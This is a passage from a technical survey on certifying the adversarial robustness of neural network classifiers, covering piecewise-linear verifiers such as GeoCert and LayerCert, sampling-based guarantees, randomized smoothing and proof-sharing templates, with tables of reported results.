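| 5 × 20 | 100 | 82 (9.5 s) | 44 (3.4 s) | 30 (2.1 s) |
| 2 × 50 | 100 | 1,740 (253 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 4 × 30 | 120 | 18 (1.5 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 11 (0.6 s) |
| 3 × 50 | 150 | 1,567 (410 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |

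On the 3 × 50 network, LayerCert solved more problems than GeoCert. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, because every method timed out on at least one picture, and a faster method solves more problems before the time limit.

GeoCert needed 21 times as many linear programs for one network with 100 neurons as for the other, and it needed the fewest for the network with 120 neurons. The maximum radius was the same in every case, so neither the number of neurons nor the maximum radius explains the differences. The distance to the nearest class boundary may explain part of them, but the paper does not report that distance.

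In a second set of tests, with Euclidean distance and a maximum radius of 3, LayerCert was again faster than GeoCert on every network. Part of the speedup came from the optimisation software, which often failed on these problems and fell back on a slower solver.

### Replacing exact distances with projections

GeoCert and LayerCert both solve an optimisation problem for each distance. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, use a formula instead. Each face lies on a plane a·x = b, and the Euclidean distance from the reference input x₀ to that plane is

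|a·x₀ − b| / ‖a‖

The same backward pass that computes gradients in training gives a, and a GPU can process many planes at once. The face covers only part of its plane, so the distance to the face may be larger than the formula's result but never smaller. The method therefore visits every piece within the radius, and may also visit pieces outside it and on/off patterns that no input produces.

This shortcut can also leave the method without a verdict. When the plane of a class boundary comes within the radius, the method runs the network at the nearest point on that plane. If the answer there differs from the answer at x₀, the point is an adversarial example. If the answer is the same, the point lies outside the current piece, but the actual boundary may still come within the radius somewhere else, so the method returns "unknown". Searching the remaining pieces first often finds an adversarial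 example. On four MNIST networks with 100 pictures each, this reduced unknown verdicts from 40 to 15.

The next table compares the method with GeoCert at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The comparison used 100 pictures per network, with a limit of two minutes per picture.

| Network | Total neurons | Median time, projections | Safe / unsafe / unknown / timed out | Median time, GeoCert | Timed out, GeoCert |
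|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 60 | 0.012 s | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 11 s | 9 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 120 | 6.7 s | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s | 73 |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 180 | 7.4 s | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s | 80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | 800 | 0.025 s | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 | 55 s | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 0.057 s | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 | over 120 s | 50 |

The method was over 100 times faster on the network with 2,000 neurons than on the one with 180. Fromherz and colleagues had trained the Fashion-MNIST networks with a penalty that pushes both the class boundaries and the faces between pieces away from the training pictures. A ball around a picture then crosses few pieces, however many neurons the network has. This probably explains the difference in speed, although the datasets also differ and the paper does not report piece counts.

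Such training can reduce accuracy. A convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with a related penalty gave the same answer throughout a ball of radius 0.1 for 86 of 100 pictures, and the median proof took 0.058 seconds. But the answer was both correct and provably robust for only 27 of the 100.

For networks too large for the method to finish, a variant processes the nearest planes first and returns a certified radius when time runs out. After 60 seconds on three Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 neurons, the average certified Euclidean radii were 0.124, 0.134 and 0.083. FastLin, an earlier linear bounding method, took under two seconds and certified average radii of 0.078, 0.092 and 0.021.

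Volume predicts these running times poorly. Fromherz and colleagues also tested L∞ boxes of radius 0.01, which they describe as having roughly the same volume as the balls of radius 0.25. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, however, the ball's volume is about 10^207 times the box's. On the 9 × 20 network, the median time for the ball was only about 350 times as long, at 7.4 seconds compared with 0.021 seconds for the box.

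### How many pieces one hidden layer can create

With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a single flat plane through the whole input space. N neurons and n inputs give at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

pieces, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from N. The sum follows from adding the planes one at a time. The existing planes cut the new plane into sections, and each section divides one old piece in two. If R(N, n) is the maximum number of pieces, then R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), which the sum satisfies.

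A layer of 100 neurons can have at most 5,051 activation patterns with two inputs and about 1.9 × 10^13 with ten. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^N patterns of N neurons can occur, so a layer of 100 neurons that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can have all 2^100.

Only the planes that pass through the region matter. Suppose the planes of 100 neurons lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 1 from the reference input. The maximum number of pieces is then:

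| Radius r | Planes crossing the region | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 211 | 616,666 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 821 | about 1.2 × 10^9 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,051 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 100 | 5,051 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |

Up to r = 1, the maximum number of pieces grows much faster than the radius and can grow faster than the volume. With ten inputs, increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the volume by 1,024 and the maximum by about 2,000. Beyond r = 1, the volume keeps growing but the number of pieces does not.

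### Doubling the pieces with each layer

Depth can increase the number of pieces while the region stays the same. Two neurons are enough to build a tent function,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed its output into another copy of T. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first copy's output covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. It traces another as the first copy's output falls back to 0. The combined function has four linear pieces instead of two.

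Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, because every existing piece covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and the new copy bends it once in the middle. L layers with two neurons each produce 2^L pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Ten layers create 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while 20 neurons in a single layer can create at most 21 pieces from one input. If T_L is the function after L copies, the margin 1.5 − T_L(x) is never below 0.5, but GeoCert would still have to visit all 2^L pieces to prove this bound.

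The slope also doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten, so a search that uses a Lipschitz constant would need many evaluations on this network too.

### Piece counts in trained networks

Trained networks can have far fewer pieces than these limits allow. Jordan and colleagues counted the pieces in their 70-neuron network (hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10) as they enlarged an L∞ box around several pictures. At a radius of 0.19, the average safe radius, the box crossed about six pieces. When it covered every possible picture, with each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1, it contained at most 73 pieces.

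A simple upper limit on the number of linear pieces for this network is about 1.4 × 10^16. The first layer can divide the region into at most 2^10 parts. Within each part, the second layer's inputs vary in at most ten independent directions, so its 50 neurons can divide that part into at most 1.3 × 10^10 smaller ones. The last hidden layer can then divide each of these into at most 2^10 pieces.

The number of pieces grew from six to 73, a factor of about 12, while the radius grew by a factor of about five. The volume grew by a factor of at least 10^329, because the smaller box had sides no longer than 0.38 in 784 dimensions. In this network, the number of pieces therefore grew somewhat faster than the radius but far more slowly than the volume.

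This is only one small network with an easy task, and its training penalised large weights, which may have left many neurons permanently on or off. Networks for all ten digits had more pieces. GeoCert visited an average of 17.1 pieces before reaching a class boundary with the 70-neuron design, and 90.3 with the 40-neuron design, which has two layers of 20. The smaller network had about five times as many pieces to search, possibly because its first layer was wider.

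Theoretical results are less reassuring for larger networks. *Hierarchical verification for adversarial robustness* cites a 2019 upper bound by Hanin and Rolnick on the expected number of pieces, rather than the maximum. Even this bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller.

### Polynomial in neurons, exponential in inputs

The formula for one hidden layer leads to an upper limit on verification time. The algorithm in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* finds the plane on which each neuron switches, lists all the pieces between the planes, and solves one linear program per piece for each condition on the output.

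Listing the pieces is the difficult step. With 100 neurons and two inputs there are at most 5,051 pieces, but testing every on/off pattern would take 2^100 tests. Avis and Fukuda's 1996 algorithm avoids this by moving between neighbouring pieces. For N neurons and a fixed number of inputs n, the number of linear programs it solves grows at most as N^(n+1).

Including the work on each piece, the worst-case time grows as N^(n+2), multiplied by the time for one linear program. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies N^(n+2) by 16 with two inputs and by 4,096 with ten. The growth is polynomial in the number of neurons for any fixed n, but exponential in the number of inputs.

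A two-level lattice network computes q linear functions, takes the minimum within several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The order of the q values determines which function the network outputs. This order can change only on the q(q − 1)/2 planes where two of the functions are equal. With the number of groups fixed, the worst-case time grows as q^(2n+3), again multiplied by the time for one linear program.

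In tests on random lattice networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions, the time to list the regions between the planes grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of regions. Sixty-four functions produce 2,016 planes and up to 2,033,137 regions. These regions are often smaller than the linear pieces, because two functions can swap places in the order without changing the output. The algorithm may therefore do more work than it would if it visited each linear piece once.

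Neither bound on the running time depends on how far the input region extends. For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, this almost gives the kind of bound described in the first section, with a constant g and no assumption about the margin or the Lipschitz constant. However, the bound is not polynomial in n, so it is useless for images.

The result also doesn't carry over to deep networks. The ten-layer tent network has 1,024 different linear functions, so a lattice network would need at least 1,024 linear functions to compute what the tent network computes with 20 neurons. Deep, narrow networks can be hard to verify even with few inputs, as discussed in a later section.

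### Proving many pieces safe at once

A verifier that visits every piece needs time at least proportional to the number of pieces. A verifier whose running time grows more slowly than that would have to prove many pieces safe without visiting each one.

The tent network shows that this is sometimes possible. Each copy of T maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1, and proving this requires checking two linear cases. Applying this fact at every layer shows that T_L(x) never exceeds 1, so the margin 1.5 − T_L(x) is at least 0.5. For L = 20, this means checking 40 cases instead of 1,048,576 pieces. But the verifier has to find the right fact to prove. Plain interval bounds would place the output of the first copy between −2 and 2, and the error would grow with every layer.

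LayerCert's bounds also prove facts about many pieces at once. In the earlier table, they reduced the number of linear programs by a factor of 2.6 for the 3 × 20 network and 4.3 for the 2 × 50 network. A variant of GeoCert uses a Lipschitz constant to avoid searching where the margin is large. On the 40-neuron network for ten digits, it reduced the average number of pieces visited from 90.3 to 27.5. Sublinear growth would require these savings to increase with the number of pieces, and neither study tested whether they do.

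The pieces of a network are far from independent, which gives some reason to expect larger savings. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output has only 1,201 weights and biases, but they can determine 1.9 × 10^13 pieces. In this network, crossing a neuron's plane also changes the slope of the output by the same amount everywhere, so knowing the slope in one piece gives the slope in all the others. However, the lowest margin may depend on one particular combination of neurons being on, and knowing the slopes isn't enough to determine which combinations occur inside the region.

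## Certificates from random samples

A method that only evaluates the network at chosen points must cover the whole region to rule out every failure, so its work grows with the region. Random sampling avoids that growth but gives a weaker guarantee. In probabilistic verification, the network may still fail in a small part of the region. Randomized smoothing rules out failures within its certified radius, but only for a noisy version of the network, not the original, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

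### A limit on the share of failures

Suppose the network fails on more than a fraction q of the region's volume. A point drawn uniformly at random then passes with a probability below 1 − q, and M independent points all pass with a probability below

(1 − q)^M ≤ e^(−qM)

If a fraction q of the region fails, the probability that M independent random samples all miss the failures is at most a when M ≥ ln(1/a)/q. If that many samples contain no failure, a verifier can state with confidence 1 − a that at most a fraction q of the region fails. For a = q = 0.001, the verifier needs 6.91/0.001, or about 6,900 samples.

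This formula does not include the radius, the number of inputs or the number of neurons. Increasing confidence by lowering a from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples, while lowering q by the same factor multiplies it by a thousand.

The number of samples stays constant because the permitted amount of failure grows with the region. The box around a 784-pixel picture that allows changes of one grey level contains about 10^374 pictures, so allowing 0.1% of them to fail permits about 10^371 failures. To detect any failing part with a fixed volume v in a region of volume V instead, the verifier sets q = v/V and needs V·ln(1/a)/v samples, which is proportional to the region's volume. The narrow spike from the first section fails on a billionth of an interval of length 1. Detecting it with 99.9% confidence takes about 6.9 billion samples, and twice as many if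 the interval is twice as long.

### Why the guarantee does not cover attacks

Attackers search for failures rather than drawing inputs at random. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes attacks as optimisation problems, such as finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Even an attacker who can only query the network can estimate its gradient from the answers and follow it to failures that make up a tiny fraction of the region.

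In high dimensions, rare failures can also lie very close to the reference input. For example, suppose the margin in a box of radius r around a 784-pixel picture is 65r minus the sum of the changes to all the pixels. At a random point in the box, the positive and negative changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 16.2r. The sum exceeds 65r at only about 0.003% of points, so 6,900 samples would miss every failure about 82% of the time. But an attacker can bring the margin to zero by raising every pixel by 0.083r, a twelfth of the permitted change.

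The guarantee is more useful against disturbances that really are random, such as sensor noise, provided the verifier samples from the same distribution.

### Mapping the safe parts of a region

Sampling can also show where a network is safe when part of the region fails. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, study the problem of listing all the safe parts. It is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their program, ε-ProVe, finds an approximate answer by splitting the input region:

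1. Evaluate the network at 3,500 random points in a box.
2. If all of them pass, label the box safe. If all of them fail, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each safe box fails. This guarantee requires about 1,400 samples for a single box. For it to hold for up to 10,000 boxes at once, each box needs only about 3,250 samples, because the number per box grows logarithmically with the number of boxes. The total work still grows with the number of boxes tested.

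| Network | Safe boxes | Share labelled safe | Comparison value | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first example | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Two inputs, second example | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 s |
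| Aircraft collision avoidance 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 100% (sampled) | 0.4 s |

The exact counts for the two small networks took over three hours each. The sampled values came from a million random points and took about half a second, but they give only the share of inputs that are safe, not where those inputs are. The conventional verifier VeriNet confirmed that the whole region is safe for the last network.

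Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for another two-input network. It found failures in only two of them, covering 0.031% and 0.049% of the box, below the permitted 0.5%. The rule ε-ProVe uses to choose its cuts strongly affects the number of safe boxes and the running time. On collision-avoidance network 2.1, five rules produced between 1,613 and 31,515 safe boxes and took between 27 seconds and 5 minutes.

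A second guarantee, that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe area, depends strongly on the number of inputs, n. Let ε be the smallest side of a box, as a fraction of the region's side. The theorem requires the permitted share of failures in a box to be smaller than ε^n, and it gives no guarantee unless ε is at most 1/3. With a permitted share of 0.5%, both conditions can hold for at most four inputs. For more inputs, the number of samples per box would have to grow exponentially with n.

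### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to x many times and returns the answer that f gives most often. Formally,

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + e) = c

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed this as a certified defence in 2019, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius it can guarantee.

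Let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer c on noisy copies of x. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift too, and p may fall. Among all classifiers with the same p at x, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with all its failures on the far side. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ^-1 for its inverse. For a probability p to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at distance σΦ^-1(p) from x. After the shift, c has probability

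Φ(Φ^-1(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above 1/2, so c is still the most common answer, as long as ‖δ‖ is below

R = σΦ^-1(p)

Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so R is a certified radius for g. For example, R is 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. This formula uses only the probability of the top class and treats all the others as a single class. If the second most common class has probability p₂, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ^-1(p) − Φ^-1(p₂)), which is larger than R when several classes share the remaining probability.

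The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. It requires Euclidean distance and Gaussian noise with the same σ at every input in the ball. It certifies only g, so the original network's answer may still change within the radius.

The result is closely related to the one-pass Lipschitz certificate, which divides the margin at one input by the Lipschitz constant K. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ^-1(p), as a function of x, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Dividing its value at x by this constant gives R. Smoothing therefore gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant without constraining its weights.

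### The number of samples for a larger radius

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. If the bound is above 1/2, the procedure uses it in the formula for R. Otherwise it abstains. With a = 0.001, the chance that the procedure returns a false certificate is at most 0.1%. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a form of security, also describes these certificates as relying on confidence bounds for sampled estimates.

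In the best case, all M samples agree. The lower bound on p is then a^(1/M), and

R = σΦ^-1(a^(1/M))

Solving for M gives ln(1/a)/(−ln(1 − q)), where q = 1 − Φ(R/σ). For small q this is the same ln(1/a)/q as in probabilistic verification, because the procedure has to show that at most a fraction q of the noisy copies get a different answer. At 99.9% confidence:

| Certified radius R | Permitted share q of different answers | Samples needed if all agree |
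|---|---|---|
| σ | 15.9% | 40 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | about 300 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | 0.0032% | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | 0.000029% | about 24 million |

At fixed σ, the number of samples grows roughly as e^(R²/(2σ²)), which is faster than exponential in the radius. Doubling the radius from 2σ to 4σ requires about 730 times as many samples. The same doubling multiplies the volume of a ball in 784 dimensions by 10^236, so the number of samples grows far more slowly than the volume.

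A better statistical method cannot reduce the figures in the table. If a classifier has a flat boundary slightly less than 4σ from x, a procedure that certified 4σ after only 100,000 agreeing samples would falsely certify it about 4% of the time, rather than 0.1%.

Fewer samples can be enough when p is well above the required value. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) presents a procedure that checks the evidence as samples arrive and stops once it is sufficient. The procedure uses an optimal number of samples, up to a constant factor. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses far fewer samples by treating the observed share of agreeing answers as normally distributed. This approximation is least reliable when nearly all samples agree, the case that produces large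 radii.

More samples also cannot raise R above σΦ^-1(p). If the true probability is 0.99, the radius never exceeds 2.33σ.

### More noise instead of more samples

The table gives the radius as a multiple of σ, so a larger σ yields a larger radius from the same number of samples. The two-neuron network is the best case for this because its answer is right everywhere, so every noisy copy agrees at any noise level and smoothing leaves its answers unchanged. About 300 samples certify a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1,000 with σ = 500.

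An image classifier needs the details that noise destroys. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on noisy pictures and found that accuracy fell as σ rose:

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Too much noise can remove the certificate. Gaussian noise in n dimensions has a typical length of σ√n. If the correct class fills only a ball of radius 1 in 30 dimensions, more than half the noisy copies of its centre land outside the ball once σ exceeds about 0.18, so the most common answer is wrong. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that the certified radius shrinks to zero at σ = 0.184 in a 30-dimensional example of this kind, and that this threshold falls as the dimension grows.

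Smoothing also slows ordinary predictions, because g has to classify many noisy copies to give one answer. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but g abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the probabilities of two classes almost equal, so that g usually abstains.

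### Why the radius shrinks in the maximum norm

The Euclidean radius R = σΦ^-1(p) does not depend directly on the number of inputs n, but the corresponding L∞ radius is R/√n, as with LipNeXt's Euclidean certificates. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so a Euclidean radius of 3 allows all of them to change at once by less than two levels out of 255 each.

Choosing a different noise distribution does not remove this factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates, like the margin in the earlier attack example. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√n. Unless p is extremely close to 1, the sum is within a few multiples of σ√n of the class boundary. Changing every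 coordinate by t moves the sum by nt, so a change of a few times σ/√n per coordinate reaches the boundary.

For two classes and p of at least 1/2, their theorem limits the certified L∞ radius to

σ / √(2n(1 − p))

At p = 0.99 this is 7.07σ/√n, about three times the 2.33σ/√n that Gaussian noise already achieves. Noise spread uniformly over a box gives a smaller radius, which falls as 1/n.

The theorem covers certificates that use only the probabilities of the top two classes, with symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate that uses more information could be larger. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which collects such information, as a possible way around the limit.

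*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the Euclidean radius to 5/√n times the radius of a ball containing roughly a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the ball's radius grows as σ√n, so the factors of √n cancel. The theorem therefore forces the Euclidean radius to shrink as n grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

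Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and cancels part of their noise, so σ could grow as √n without hiding the content, which would keep the L∞ radius constant. Kumar and colleagues found partial support for this when they compared versions of CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side. At σ = 0.12, the classifier's accuracy rose enough with picture size that even the L∞ radius grew.

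But designers usually use larger images for harder tasks. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, yet at σ = 0.25 the typical Euclidean radius on ImageNet was not much larger. The L∞ radius was therefore smaller by nearly the full factor of √49 = 7.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before the classifier sees the picture. The cleaned picture can still differ from the original in misleading ways. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore search for noise that leads to especially misleading pictures and train the classifier on them. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet are much higher than those from 2019:

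| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% |

Ordinary accuracy was 79% for radii up to 1 and 68% for larger ones. The new results come from only 100 test pictures, so each percentage has a standard error of up to five points.

At radius 1, the certified accuracy from smoothing is still far above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, the network with a built-in Lipschitz constant. But LipNeXt needs one evaluation per certificate, while Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 samples, each of which passes through a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the two accuracies are close. Smoothing certified 69.6% of 500 pictures at radius 0.25, and LipNeXt certified 68.6% at the slightly larger radius of 72/255, or about 0.28.

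All these designs fix σ in advance, although the best value differs between pictures. Letting σ vary freely would invalidate the proof, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that even small variations cause problems in high dimensions, because Gaussians with different σ overlap less and less as n grows. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this by proving that σ stays constant near each input. One smoothed network selects σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which its selection does not change. A second smoothed network then classifies the picture with that σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two chances of error add up.

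Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per certificate. The table gives certified accuracy at several Euclidean radii, with ordinary accuracy in the first column of results.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
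| Chosen for each picture | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The zeros occur because 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, even if they all agree. This limit is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Choosing σ for each picture avoids these cut-offs, but is less accurate at small radii than a fixed σ of 0.25. The classifier for this method also had extra training, unlike the fixed-σ versions. The method took an average of 22.58 seconds per certificate on one RTX 4090 GPU, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

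*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates how noise would pass through that function. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast and, on CIFAR-10, a certified accuracy of 81.0% when the absolute changes to all colour values add up to at most 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. These figures describe the linear approximation, so they are guarantees for the network only if the approximation error has a proven bound.

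## Reusing proofs across regions

Testing a classifier usually involves thousands of regions, such as a box around each test picture. A verifier may also have to cut one large region into many parts. Most verifiers start every proof from scratch, even when the regions are very similar. If they could reuse earlier work, the total time might grow more slowly than the number of regions.

Reusing proofs can reduce verification time by a constant factor or make it grow more slowly with the number of regions, r. A constant-factor saving might cut the time to a third whether r is 100 or 10,000. If the time grew as √r instead of r, the saving would increase with r, and a hundred times as many regions would take only ten times as long. Only slower growth could make verification sublinear, and a speed-up measured at a single value of r cannot show that growth has slowed.

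### Templates from earlier proofs

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, reuse the bounds that a one-pass verifier computes inside the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Search for the largest L∞ radius around a picture that the verifier can prove safe.
2. Take the bounds from that proof at some layer k and enclose them in a box, with one interval per neuron.
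3. Shrink the box until the verifier can prove that every point in it leads to the right answer. This box is the template.
4. For each new region, compute bounds up to layer k. If they lie inside the template, the region is safe. If they don't, finish the proof in the usual way.

Checking whether the bounds lie inside the template takes only two comparisons per neuron. The method is sound, and it proves at least as many regions safe as the original verifier because it runs that verifier whenever the bounds don't lie inside the template.

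One use is verifying that a network withstands patches, small squares in which an attacker can change every pixel to any value. A 2 × 2 patch fits into an MNIST picture in 729 positions, and each position needs its own proof. None of these regions lies inside an L∞ box of radius 0.1, where every pixel can change, but only slightly. But inside the network, the bounds for the patch often lie within those for the box. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, this happened for 61% of randomly chosen patches after the first layer and 83% after the fifth.

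Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons matches become more common in later layers. Bounds get looser with every layer, so the box's bounds have more room to contain others. Later layers also respond less to individual pixels and more to what the picture shows, so the internal values for similar pictures tend to become more alike.

The method also applies to rotations. Bounds for a wide range of angles are too loose, so a verifier splits the range into r narrower ranges and proves each separately. If the full range doubles and the parts keep the same width, r doubles too.

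### How much time a template can save

Suppose a network has L layers that each take the same time, and the template is at layer k. A share ρ of the regions match it. If there are so many regions that the time for building the template is negligible, and comparing bounds takes no time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − ρ(1 − k/L))

In tests on seven-layer networks, a template at layer 2 matched 85.6% of the patches on MNIST and 27.1% on CIFAR-10. With these match rates, the formula gives speed-ups of 2.6 times on MNIST and 1.2 times on CIFAR-10. A template at a later layer would match more regions, but each match would save less work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's largest speed-up as 2.9 times.

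Even if every region matches, the speed-up cannot exceed L/k, because each region must still pass through the first k of the network's L layers. The total time therefore remains proportional to the number of regions. Fischer and colleagues note that their method has the same asymptotic running time as the verifier it uses, so the saving is a constant factor.

### Why templates often fail

Das and colleagues tested templates on 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. They trained six on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, using a different training method for each network within a dataset. For 100 pictures per network, they generated three kinds of regions: patches; small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness; and arbitrary changes to 1 to 30 randomly chosen pixels.

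At the second layer of the MNIST networks, about 80% of regions matched a template with one certified training method and fewer than 60% with another. Ordinary training and training on adversarial examples generally produced fewer matches, and on CIFAR-10 their match rates were low at every layer.

Das and colleagues explain most of this variation in terms of unstable neurons. If a region's bounds lie inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the region is also unstable for the template, because the template's interval for that neuron contains the region's. A template that covers many regions must therefore include the unstable neurons of all of them. Suppose 20 regions each have ten unstable neurons in a layer of 200. The template can have as few as ten unstable neurons if the regions share the same ten. But if every region has a different ten, all 200 are unstable in the template,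 and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Using many narrower templates doesn't solve the problem, because building and checking them also takes time.

To measure this, Das and colleagues counted "jointly stable" neurons, which are stable in at least a given share of the regions. Layers with more jointly stable neurons usually had more matches. In the first layer, the count generally fell quickly as the required share rose, which is consistent with that layer's low match rates.

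Some early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks had many jointly stable neurons but few matches. The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. Beyond x = 1, both neurons are always on and therefore stable. But a template has a separate interval for each neuron, so it can only prove a stretch shorter than 0.5 safe, just like interval bounds on a box. The number of templates needed therefore grows in proportion to r.

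Das and colleagues also built FastCert, a program that determines whether templates are worth using. For each picture, it tries one, two or four templates per layer on 200 sample regions. It keeps a template only if the expected time saved exceeds the time needed to build and check it. They compared FastCert with the earlier strategy of always placing one template at layers 2 and 3. The table gives some results for a zonotope verifier, with speed-ups relative to using no templates.

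| Dataset and training | Matches, fixed layers | Speed-up, fixed layers | Matches, FastCert | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified against patches (larger network) | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial examples | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, certified against patches (larger network) | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
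| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.99 |

A speed-up below 1 means templates made verification slower. Across all 48 combinations of network, verifier and source of regions, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy.

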